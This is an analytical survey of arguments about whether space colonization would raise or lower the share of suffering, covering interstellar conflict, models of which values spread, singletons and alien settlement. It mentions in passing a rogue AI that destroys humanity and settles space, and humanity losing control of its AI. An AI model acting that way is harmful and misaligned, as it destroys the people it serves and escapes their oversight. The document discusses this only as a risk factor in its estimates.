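How civilization spreads will partly determine whether future agents have rivals to fight or threaten. Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that expansion would make catastrophic war very hard to prevent, and summarized the argument in Nautilus in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). In Torres's view, settlers on different planets would evolve apart, and would use technology to change their bodies and minds even faster. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge. Eventually they might be unable to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

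Distrust could then lead to a *security dilemma*, in which one side arms itself for defense, the other thinks it is preparing to attack, and both keep arming although neither wants war. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people escape this problem by accepting a government strong enough to keep the peace, which he called a Leviathan. Torres doubts that a Leviathan could work across interstellar distances. A call for help from a planet 20 light-years away would take 20 years to arrive, and a fleet traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to get there.

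Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. With perhaps billions of species in space, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Weapons such as redirected asteroids could destroy a civilization before it struck back, so a frightened neighbor might attack first. Two more hopeful theories hold that democracies, or countries that trade with each other, rarely go to war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs the *Futures* paper, reports Torres's reply that nothing guarantees space colonies will be democracies or trading partners.

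The blog post also points out that the argument, read cautiously, shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. It adds that isolation might even reduce the danger, because colonies 200 light-years apart that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about.

Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds that an attacking fleet would face enormous logistical problems, while defenders could concentrate their forces and destroy anything worth stealing. Even if people had colonized 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended, so a civilization that wanted resources would do better to go there. He also calculates that tearing the Milky Way apart would take at least as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and tens of millions of years. (Torres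 had suggested that future weapons might destroy entire galaxies.)

These are good reasons to doubt that plunder would motivate interstellar war, but they apply less to threats. A threatener could create miserable minds on its own computers and send a message instead of a fleet. The blogger's question also has an answer if the recipient is an altruist, who may care about suffering 200 light-years away. Distance would still be an obstacle, because a demand and its reply would take 400 years, and the altruist might be unable to check whether the minds existed.

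Cirkovic also argues that descendants who no longer evolve by natural selection should lose the aggression it produced. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks war has other important sources. Fearon's explanations partly meet that burden, since North and South could end up at war without aggressive instincts if they disagreed about their chances of winning or could not trust a promise.

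Gottlieb compares the danger with what would happen if people stayed on Earth. He argues that new technologies will probably change human bodies and minds either way, and that distance might make this safer by allowing researchers to work in isolation. Cirkovic makes a similar point, adding that hostile groups can reach each other much more easily on one planet. But Gottlieb concedes that "there really may be an issue here." He cites an estimate by the writer Kevin Kohler, based on historical empires, that a government can work only if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. Gottlieb infers that a government could rule only as far as about six light-months from its capital. Mars is well within that range, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away.

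Cirkovic is more hopeful about nearby stars, especially if people live much longer, and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires. Kohler's estimate, based on several large empires, suggests that Cirkovic is too optimistic. Both views imply that settling the Solar System need not produce the anarchy Torres describes, but that a civilization spread across the galaxy would find it very hard to govern itself from one center.

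Even a catastrophic war need not cause much suffering. Gottlieb notes that if a civilization dies suddenly and completely, its members don't suffer from it. Torres also predicts, in a *Futures* paper, that civilizations will live in "perpetual anxiety" when they aren't fighting. If that is right, the long periods of fear between wars could cause far more suffering than the wars.

### Does reaching the stars require cooperation?

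Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two reasons to expect powerful agents to cooperate. Compromise usually benefits everyone involved. Coordination also seems essential for averting many extinction risks, so a civilization that survives to settle space has probably learned to coordinate.

A civilization's survival is stronger evidence that it is well coordinated if uncoordinated civilizations are less likely to survive. If half of all possible civilizations are well coordinated, and 90% of those survive to settle space compared with 30% of the others, then three quarters of the survivors will be well coordinated. If 80% of the uncoordinated ones also survive, through luck or because their technology is less dangerous than we fear, only about 53% of the survivors will be well coordinated.

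DiGiovanni calls the forecast of cooperation generally sensible but objects, citing Clifton's research agenda, that game theory gives several reasons why rational actors might systematically forgo huge gains from trade. In one example, two sides, North and South, both know that war will destroy 40 of the 100 units at stake, and they may still fight. Showing that both sides would gain from cooperating is therefore not enough to show that they will cooperate.

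That answers the claim about incentives better than the claim about survival. A civilization that had controlled its most dangerous technologies would presumably have solved some bargaining problems already, but on one planet, where messages arrive almost at once and inspectors can visit within days. Its colonies might lose those advantages as they spread. The civilization could try to settle the terms before anyone left, for instance by giving every colony AI systems that have to keep the peace, but this would work only if the commitments lasted as long as the colonies.

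### Rival powers and a single civilization

How conflict affects the share of suffering depends on what the conflict does. The table uses the earlier spending model, in which 1% of resources go to creating happiness and 0.01% to creating suffering. This deliberate spending produces 1,000 times as much experience as other spending, and half of the experience from other spending is suffering. All the figures are invented.

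| Future | Suffering share | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 5.4% | 0.59 |
| An arms race takes half of the spending on happiness | 9.8% | 0.60 |
| Threateners spend enough to raise deliberate suffering to 1% of resources | 50% | 10.5 |
| A sudden war painlessly destroys half of everything | 5.4% | 0.30 |
| Peace, in a civilization ten times as large | 5.4% | 5.9 |

The arms race nearly doubles the share of suffering but hardly changes the total, because it mainly prevents happiness. This assumes that the experiences involved in military spending are no worse than those involved in other ordinary spending. Executed threats raise both the share and the total enormously, because they use resources specifically to make minds suffer. The sudden war lowers the total and leaves the share unchanged.

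A small chance of widespread threats raises expected total suffering proportionally more than it raises the average share. If the third future has a 1% probability and peace has 99%, expected total suffering is about 17% higher than under certain peace, while the average share rises only from 5.4% to 5.8%.

More contact between rival powers could raise the share of suffering through threats, fear and military spending. It could also lower the share by allowing trade. Tomasik expects that two civilizations could usually both gain from a bargain if each values additional control less as it gains more. Clifton's initial view is that a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely, at least once it had achieved dominance, but he adds that research on international relations suggests the relationship is more complicated.

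No published work appears to estimate how much conflict would change the share of suffering. *Risks of space colonization* (Kovic, 2021) lists conflict as one of three types of risk that could create enormous disvalue, in some cases orders of magnitude more than all the positive value humankind could have. If that disvalue were suffering, the share of suffering in those cases would be close to 100%, though this is a possible outcome rather than the expected one.

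In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt surveys the risks of astronomical suffering from space colonization, including warfare and totalitarian rule among human colonists and competition between expansionist civilizations at the frontier. He gives illustrative estimates of the total suffering these risks could involve, and argues that people shouldn't begin irreversible colonization while they can't reliably prevent such catastrophes. His argument requires only that their probability be reliably above zero, so someone could accept it and still expect conflict to account for a tiny part of future experience.

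A single coordinated civilization could grow without suffering from conflict, unless it met extraterrestrial rivals. Its total suffering could still increase, as in the last row of the table. Gottlieb wouldn't call that increase a suffering catastrophe, because he reserves the term for futures in which lives on the whole are vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. Peace also doesn't guarantee a low share of suffering. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose case against space expansion Gottlieb discusses, warns that expansion could make totalitarian rule more likely, and a government with no rivals could oppress its subjects for a very long time.

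## Models of which values spread

Whoever controls a civilization's resources decides how much to spend on happy minds, so forecasting the share of suffering partly means forecasting who will be in control. The earlier spending model shows how much depends on this. Suppose altruists devote 5% of whatever they control to creating happiness, and nobody creates suffering on purpose. As before, deliberate spending yields 1,000 times as much experience as other spending, and half of the experience from other spending is suffering. If altruists control 1% of all resources, the share of suffering is 33%. It is 4.5% if they control 20%, and 1.6% if they control 60%. (Total suffering falls by only 3% between the first case and the last.)

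Most attempts to predict who will gain control borrow from evolutionary biology. If some values help the people who hold them grow richer or more numerous, those values should gradually take over. The predictions differ on which values those are.

### The advantage of patience

Christiano rejects the common fear that competition will eventually eliminate all empathy. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can compete first and use the resources he gains for altruistic ends later. Christiano therefore thinks that selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors end up with more money. People who care about the future may have more children, and people who care what government looks like in a century will use their influence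 to shape it instead of pursuing short-term victories.

Compound growth makes this effect strong. Suppose a patient investor owns 1% of the world's wealth, and her fortune grows by 4% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. She will own half of all wealth after about 157 years, and over 98% after 300.

Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look much like this. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backward from distant goals, so the ones that multiplied were those with a direct urge to reproduce. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and charitable foundations slowly drift toward the values of the general population because of the staff they have to hire. Machines that plan far ahead and pass on their goals intact would remove both obstacles.

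One commenter doubted that people could build such machines in time, or that the machines would be efficient enough to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

Christiano expects most long-term wishes to be fairly benign, though patient people might still want terrible things. One reason is that people tend to make more socially praiseworthy judgments when they think about the far future. He also thinks that even someone who mainly wants their own nation to flourish wants something close to what an altruist wants. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

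Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, replies that egoists can be patient too. A person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about events millions of years away. Corporations, rich people and the US military already plan strategically, and Tomasik doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. By default, he expects the balance between altruism and egoism to stay roughly as it is among today's elites.

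Tomasik also distinguishes cooperation among the powerful, which competition rewards, from compassion for the powerless, which it may not reward. He thinks cooperation will probably persist but is unsure about compassion. If most future minds are powerless, the share of suffering depends more on compassion.

### A model of competing groups

Christiano's argument is verbal. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests it with the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how competing strategies spread through a population:

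d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the fraction of the population in group *i*, and *t* is time. The group's propagation rate, *f*ᵢ, is how fast it grows, whether by having children, making converts or copying itself. The population's average rate, *f̄*, is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its fraction of the population. A group's fraction rises when its rate is above average and falls when it is below.

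Crawford first considers two groups. "Aligned longtermists" care about the far future and have values like Christiano's, while "shorttermists" don't care much about the far future. If the longtermists' growth rate exceeds the shorttermists' by a constant amount *a*, their ratio to shorttermists is multiplied by e^(*at*) after time *t*. Starting from a 1% share with an advantage of 0.5 per period, the longtermists reach 11% after five periods and 60% after ten.

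A group with a smaller advantage takes much longer to grow. Crawford writes that an advantage of 10% would take the group from 1% to 5% in seven periods, but his equation gives only 2% at that point and doesn't give 5% until about period 16.5. A period could be a year or a decade. If it is a decade, the group would reach 5% nearly a century later than Crawford writes.

Any constant advantage eventually brings a group close to 100%, but an advantage that fades may not. If the advantage starts at 0.5 and halves every five periods, the longtermists level off at about 27%. The long-run share therefore depends on how large the advantage is at first and how long it lasts.

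Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something Christiano would hate. They start at 0.2% of the population and have an advantage of 0.8 over the shorttermists.

| Period | Longtermists, with no fanatics | Longtermists, with fanatics | Fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 8.4 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 71% |
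| 20 | 99.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

At first the longtermists do almost as well as they would without fanatics, since nearly everyone they compete with is a shorttermist. Their share peaks at about 20%, when the fanatics have raised the population's average growth rate to that of the longtermists. It then falls, although the longtermists' growth rate never changes.

In the spending model, the longtermists' 1.2% in period 20 gives a suffering share of 31% if the fanatics are indifferent to welfare. If the fanatics also devote 0.1% of their resources to making heretics suffer, the share rises to 57% and total suffering roughly triples.

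Crawford doesn't predict this outcome. He finds it rather implausible that one fanatical group would outgrow the longtermists forever, but also implausible that the longtermists would always outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatics have spread quickly in frightening times, as the Nazis did in the 1930s, and slowly at other times. In one variant of his model, ten fanatical groups take turns growing fast while the other nine shrink relative to everyone else. The longtermists start at 5% and grow at a steady rate, slower than the group whose turn it is but faster than the other nine. After every fanatical group has had one turn, the equation puts the longtermists at about 95%, even though one of the fanatical groups was growing faster at every moment.

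Crawford also weights people by their influence, because a larger group isn't always more powerful. Longtermists may reason better and compromise more readily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power by force. Longtermists may even have less influence than shorttermists, because they worry about unforeseen consequences and about whether their own values are right. Someone who cares only about the next few years doesn't hesitate for these reasons and may accidentally reshape institutions for centuries.

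Crawford acknowledges that once the model includes influence, its results depend entirely on propagation rates that are very hard to estimate. His equation can show which rates would favor altruists but not what the actual rates are, and he knows of no principled way to assign precise probabilities to the possible outcomes.

### Does caring about suffering slow expansion?

One could try to infer growth rates from the values themselves. Buhler (2023) argues in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that concern about suffering is a handicap in a race to settle space. He calls this the "upside-focused colonist curse."

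Buhler imagines two groups competing for the same territory. Both value pleasure, but only the first cares about avoiding suffering. Settling space as fast as possible would cause some suffering, perhaps one unit for every ten units of pleasure. The first group spends time and resources on avoiding this suffering, or wonders whether to expand at all, so the second expands faster. After enough competition, agents who care little about suffering will probably control the largest civilizations, which count most toward the size-weighted share.

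Even so, the curse doesn't necessarily lead to a high share of suffering. The winners in Buhler's example still want pleasure, and if they create ten units of it for every unit of suffering, suffering is about 9% of what they create. That is below the 20% that earlier examples assumed for a world without expansion. Total suffering would be enormous, though, and nobody in power would be trying to reduce it.

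Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that kind civilizations would be almost as competitive as ruthless ones. He compared "Eudaimonians," who want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, with "Locusts," who only want to expand. Both would send out self-replicating probes, which need an AI, star charts and a huge amount of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy people later might add a billionth to this data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the probes' progress far more.

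Even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if the race could go on forever, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to keep the Eudaimonians' instructions from mutating along the way.

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), an earlier post, Buhler accepts that this kind of argument could make selection much weaker for some values. He disagrees with Shulman about when kindness becomes a disadvantage. Shulman assumes that it is almost no disadvantage until the territory is secure. That is plausible for the goal of creating happy people, because the Eudaimonians can wait until the end of the expansion to create them. Buhler points out that agents can't postpone avoiding harm in the same way. If suffering minds would help to run the expansion, anyone who objects to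 using them has to find an alternative before setting out. Agents who want to avoid a disastrous conflict with other civilizations also have to prepare before they set out.

A commenter on Buhler's earlier post suggested that the number of routes to the most advanced technology might determine whether compassionate civilizations can compete. If every route requires programs that suffer, civilizations that refuse to create them will fall behind, but if there are many routes, a careful civilization can take a painless one. The answer may therefore depend on whether useful computation requires suffering, which West and Buhler couldn't resolve.

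### How many rounds of competition?

Even a real handicap for careful colonists matters only if competition lasts long enough. Suppose careful and careless colonists are equally common at first, but careful ones establish slightly fewer new colonies in each generation. The table shows the careful colonists' share of all colonists.

| Fewer colonies per generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
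|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 48% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.004% | Almost zero |

In the first row, Shulman's trillionth is taken as a loss of colonies, and the careful colonists keep their share throughout. With a 1% loss, they do well for ten generations but have almost vanished after a thousand.

Sandberg (2018) argues in *Space races* that a technologically mature civilization could send probes directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. Expansion would then probably take few generations, which leaves less room for selection. He also calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. By the same calculation, a civilization could spend a thousand years planning how to avoid causing suffering and make up for the delay with probes about one part in a million faster.

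Delay is more dangerous if rivals use the time to take nearby resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group launches at once with 80% of a solar system's resources and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it set off directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. The poorer group arrives first only because it spends the delay expanding, so careful colonists who spent the same years thinking would fall behind.

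Another commenter on Buhler's earlier post guessed that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because changing which values prevail takes many different agents competing for a long time. The commenter thought the people trying to control advanced AI were only somewhat more power-hungry than average. Buhler answered that the race for space hasn't started, so its effects wouldn't be visible yet. He is uncertain how strong the selection will be.

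### The frontier and what lies behind it

The economist Robin Hanson built the first detailed model of selection among space colonists. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) assumes that colonists have varied values, act independently and travel in short hops between "oases" such as stars, each owned by whoever reaches it first. If this goes on long enough, the only colonists left at the leading edge are those who move at the highest speed they can sustain, because slower ones have fallen behind.

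*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes space colonists selected for speed, who use up each oasis of resources quickly and spend almost nothing on luxuries. Their lives would be harsh, and on average only one of all the probes launched from an oasis survives to settle another. But Hanson adds that the colonists could still find value and happiness, as people do now in hard circumstances. The model therefore predicts how they would use their resources, but not how they would feel.

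Hanson also notes in the 1998 paper that most of the colonized universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, and he expected the few stragglers to hurry to catch up. The 2008 chapter allows that some colonists will stay where they are and develop the leftover resources. The race selects only weakly against leaving such people behind. They could defend those resources against later arrivals, and their values could be almost arbitrary.

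This helps Shulman's side of the argument, because a lineage could race as ruthlessly as its rivals and still leave behind colonists who build happy societies, provided it left them enough resources. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Even if they do, up to 95% of those descendants might live quite differently.

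### Selection without kindness or cruelty

Hanson (2021) later extended the argument beyond the frontier in *On Evolved Values*. He predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. People today want sex, status and children for a mix of implicit, evolved reasons. A mind that understood its goal directly could pursue it better in unfamiliar environments. Hanson expects this shift whether our descendants are biological or artificial.

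Such descendants would be neither altruists nor sadists. The share of suffering would depend on whether the minds that reproduce best happen to feel good. Selection could favor happiness or suffering. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly.

Assadi's main historical example, the spread of farming, shows that a way of life can spread while making the people who adopt it worse off. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory. Farming spread across nearly the whole world, though few people would have chosen the change.

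In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways this could happen to digital minds. In the first, minds gradually hand over their thinking to specialized modules until nobody conscious remains. That would end both suffering and happiness and leave the share of suffering undefined. In the second, workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive drudgery, because play, love and art no longer help anyone compete. If drudgery feels bad, the share could be very high.

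Bostrom uses both scenarios to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing better lives, and he doesn't predict either one. He also points out that happy minds could lose the competition without dying out. They might survive in undiminished numbers while faster-growing minds took everything else. The overall share of suffering would then approach the share among the faster-growing minds.

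### Ending the competition

All these arguments require competition to continue. Assadi identifies three things that could stop it from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its rivals. Someone who gives a 60% chance to there being no world government, a 70% chance to there being no strong agreement in that case, and a 50% chance to defense also failing to help should put the chance of an unchosen future at no less than 21%. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing else could prevent such a future.)

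Assadi calls a future unchosen if it develops in a direction almost nobody would have picked. He leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

Bostrom thinks only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. A country that taxed drudgery and subsidized happier ways of living would be outcompeted by countries that didn't. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could adopt such policies without that risk. Hanson agrees that a strong civilization-wide government could stop evolution, but doesn't think it would be worth it. He fears that such a civilization would slowly decay, and its control over evolution would last only until it met aliens who were still competing.

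Competition could also weaken without a singleton if people design their successors. *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it, and compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals. People can select for docility and obedience instead of ruthlessness. But domestication serves the breeder, and the animals can suffer as a result, as meat chickens do from painful joints. Selecting AI in the same way could produce machines that are harmless but suffer a great deal.

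Under a singleton, the share of suffering would depend on one set of policies instead of on what competition rewards. Bostrom stresses in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but warns that its rulers might still simulate evolution or use minds that learn through suffering.

The timing of a singleton could matter as much as who would have won without one. If a government froze the division of power in period 5 of Crawford's race with the fanatics, the longtermists would have slightly more power than the fanatics. If it waited until period 8.4, the longtermists' share would be twice as large, but the fanatics would control half of all power. If it waited until period 20, the longtermists would have almost no power to bargain with.

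## Comparison with a universe that humans do not settle

Whether expansion raises or lowers suffering depends on what it is compared with. Most of the examples so far have compared it with an Earth that carries on alone in an otherwise empty universe. But if humans stay at home or die out, somebody else might settle the same stars. The region might also already contain suffering beings whom settlers could help. Both possibilities add suffering to the universe that humans do not settle, so they make human settlement look better.

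Space might still be settled if humans went extinct, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz name several possible settlers. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for another species to develop technology. Extraterrestrials might arrive. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably settle space too.

How much this matters depends on whether we measure the total amount of suffering or its share of experience. Suppose, using invented figures, that Earth alone has one unit of experience, 20% of it suffering. Humans could settle a region that would then hold 10^11 units, 5% of it suffering. If humans don't settle it, aliens might, and produce the same amount of experience, 10% of it suffering.

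| Chance that aliens settle if humans don't | Size-weighted share without human settlement | Average share without human settlement | Total suffering with human settlement, compared with without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 20% | 25 billion times as much |
| One in a million | 10% | 20% | 500,000 times as much |
| 30% | 10% | 17% | 1.7 times as much |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 0.8 times as much |

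Human settlement lowers the share in every row, because 5% is less than any of the alternatives, but it lowers the total only in the last row. Even a one-in-a-million chance of aliens changes the size-weighted share from Earth's 20% to the aliens' 10%, because the region is so much bigger than Earth. If the aliens' share were 2% instead, human settlement would raise the size-weighted share in the last three rows. The size-weighted share therefore depends heavily on how well aliens would treat the minds they create and very little on how likely they are to come, while the total depends on both.

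### How likely would alien settlement have to be?

To compare total suffering, Tomasik supposes that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement would cause 1. If humans do not settle space, aliens would do so with probability *P*, so the expected suffering is *P* units. Human settlement therefore causes less expected suffering only if *P* is above 50%.

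But human values might stop guiding the settlement. If the chance of this is 50% and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, expected suffering from human settlement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. *P* then has to exceed 75%.

Tomasik also considers a rogue AI that causes some other amount of suffering (here *h*), and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With a 50% chance of losing control, settlement from Earth causes an expected 0.5*h* + 0.25 units and alien settlement causes 0.5*h* + 0.5. The threshold for *P* is the first amount divided by the second, or (*h* + 0.5) / (*h* + 1). It is 50% if rogue AIs cause no suffering, and about 95% if they cause ten units. The worse a rogue AI would be, the less difference it makes that humans are kinder than aliens, because more of the expected suffering comes from a disaster that could happen to either.

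DiGiovanni puts the condition more generally. If alien settlement would be *x* times as bad as human settlement, and would happen with probability *p*, then human settlement is the lesser evil only if

*x* > 1/*p*.

In Tomasik's first case *x* is 2, which gives the 50% threshold, and in his second it is 1/0.75, which gives 75%. DiGiovanni reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess *p* at 30%, in which case aliens would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad.

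He thinks even this condition is a little too easy to meet, because other settlers would probably start later. A new species on Earth might need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions. By then, fewer galaxies would be within reach. If latecomers could settle only half as much space as humans could, they would have to be about 6.7 times as bad per unit of space to meet the condition at 30%.

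The share of suffering under human settlement also limits how much worse aliens could be. If that share would be 60%, aliens who produced the same amount of experience could cause at most 1.7 times as much suffering, even if all of that experience were suffering. They could then meet DiGiovanni's condition only if *p* exceeded 60%. If the share would be only 1%, aliens could cause up to 100 times as much suffering. People who already expect human settlement to go well can therefore more easily hope that it would spare the universe something worse.

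### Would aliens treat minds worse?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to do worse than ours by our standards. They think that what we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share it than other civilizations are. In a footnote, they express this expectation with two factors, *r* and *a*, neither of which exceeds 1. A non-human civilization's ratio of value to disvalue is *r* times that of a human one, and its total amount of value and disvalue is *a* times as large.

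Suppose a pessimist expects human settlement to contain 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and sets *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.3. Alien settlement then contains 7.5 units of happiness and 22.5 of suffering. Suffering makes up 75% of the alien total, compared with 60% of the human total, but there is much less of it. Aliens might care so little about anything we recognize as good or bad that they would create little of either.

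The two authors use this derivation to argue that pessimists should object less to human survival. With the figures above, human settlement is worth −20 (happiness minus suffering) and alien settlement −15. If there is a 30% chance of aliens, humanity's absence is worth −4.5 instead of zero. Pessimists should then consider human settlement 15.5 units worse than the alternative instead of 20, which meaningfully weakens their objection but is far from reversing it.

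Tomasik finds it plausible that humans are more compassionate than the average civilization, because they are much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He admits, however, that people tend to approve of their own society's morals regardless. He also suggests that human settlement might be worse because people would tend to simulate minds similar to their own, which are the most likely to suffer in ways we recognize. Aliens might run just as many computers but create fewer minds that we would count as suffering.

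DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence favors either side by much. Humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they engage in more planned aggression than other primates. A commenter on his essay suggested that the aliens who expand furthest might care only about spreading life, whatever its quality. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but replied that fighting such aliens could cause even more suffering. The commenter agreed, adding that compassionate humans might be worse neighbors than indifferent aliens because compassionate beings are more likely to be threatened.

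*The convergent path to the stars* starts by assuming that humanity is typical. We know very little about how a species' traits affect what its distant descendants do, so unless we find that humans are strongly abnormal, we should expect alien civilizations to produce about as much value as ours. If this is also true of suffering, *x* is 1 and DiGiovanni's condition can't be met, since *p* is never more than 1. Human settlement would then add to total suffering unless aliens were certain to come, and the share of suffering would be about the same as under alien settlement.

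One might object that we know a few relevant things about humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a civilization of intelligent ants that coordinates better than humans do and is less likely to lose control of its AI. They give the example little weight because judgments this specific are unlikely to be robust.

### How common are expanding aliens?

The best-known recent estimate comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), who ask in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. Their model assumes that evolution has to complete several "hard steps," each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance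 of producing a civilization. Since some stars will outlive the Sun by trillions of years, we should expect nearly all civilizations to arise long after ours.

Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early by supposing that "loud" (or "grabby") aliens will soon fill the universe and leave no room for new civilizations. Any civilization that sees no aliens must then have appeared before the universe filled up. They also infer that loud aliens expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would probably have seen slower ones coming. They estimate that such aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each loud civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

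Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps assumption, and builds a simpler model without it. In this model, a galaxy occasionally produces something that spreads by itself, such as a self-copying probe, and makes every galaxy it reaches unable to produce new observers. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. At either speed, a launch rate ten times higher would fill 99.9% of the universe.

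These results take the launch rate as given. We might try to estimate it from the fact that we exist and see no aliens, but researchers disagree about how to reason from our own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers like us. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were random members of whatever group of observers actually exists.

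Kipping finds that the self-sampling assumption, applied only to our existence in an unfilled region, provides little evidence about how full the universe is. The self-indication assumption favors a universe that is about 63% full, because the number of observers is greatest at that level. A higher launch rate goes with more civilizations but leaves less empty space for them to arise in.

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives very different results depending on the assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, many expanding civilizations will almost certainly arise in the part of the universe we could still affect. Under one version of the self-sampling assumption, we should be about 85% confident that none will. The second result depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can,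 humans are surprisingly early, and expanding aliens become likely again.

With Tomasik's numbers, the self-indication result would put *P* above even the 75% threshold if the aliens would reach most of the space that humans would otherwise have settled. The self-sampling result would put it at 15% or less. Tomasik thought it hard to defend a probability above 75%, although he knew of an argument for a high one. So the answer to whether human settlement would increase total suffering could depend on an unsolved problem about how to reason from our own existence.

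If aliens are very common, human settlement also matters less overall. In the scenario that best fits the evidence in the Center on Long-Term Risk model, a civilization from Earth would hold at least 100,000 galaxies, but only about 0.1% of the space it could in principle affect. Others would take much of the rest. If experience were spread evenly across that space, what humans did with their own territory could change its suffering share by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

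An empty-looking sky may be weaker evidence than these models suggest. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilizations are highly visible. If machine industry can spread quietly, the lack of visible aliens limits how many loud civilizations there could be but is weaker evidence about quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow that alien territory may look only subtly different, in which case astronomers might find its borders as long circular arcs in the sky. If there are quiet aliens, some of the minds humans might meet, help or harm already exist.

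### Rescuing those who already suffer

The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. If space already contains a lot of suffering, settlers might reduce the total even if they did not keep worse settlers out.

Tomasik likes the idea of rescuing extraterrestrials but doubts that it would achieve much. Nobody has found any, and most of them might be something like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to use the energy unless they planned to mine the planets anyway. Capsules of microbes would also be easier to send out than probes that could transform an ecosystem, so a civilization with mixed motives could spread wildlife faster than it rescued any.

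Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a wider range of beneficiaries in mind. With more knowledge and reflection, people might conclude that the universe is already full of things that matter morally, perhaps even in fundamental physics. The authors offer a rough estimate, which they label "wild guesses," of whether future agents would relieve more disvalue than they created. It rests on these assumptions:

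- There is a 20% probability that the universe already contains such beings or things.
- If it does, altruists will spend 25% of their resources on reducing the disvalue there.
- Altruists have 40 times as many resources as anti-altruists, who want to create disvalue.
- It costs as much to relieve a unit of disvalue as to create one.

For each unit that anti-altruists spend, altruists spend 40. A quarter of that, or ten units, goes to relief if there is anything to relieve. Since the chance of that is 20%, expected relief is two units, against one unit of new disvalue. (The authors work with percentages of all this spending and get about 5% against 2.5%.)

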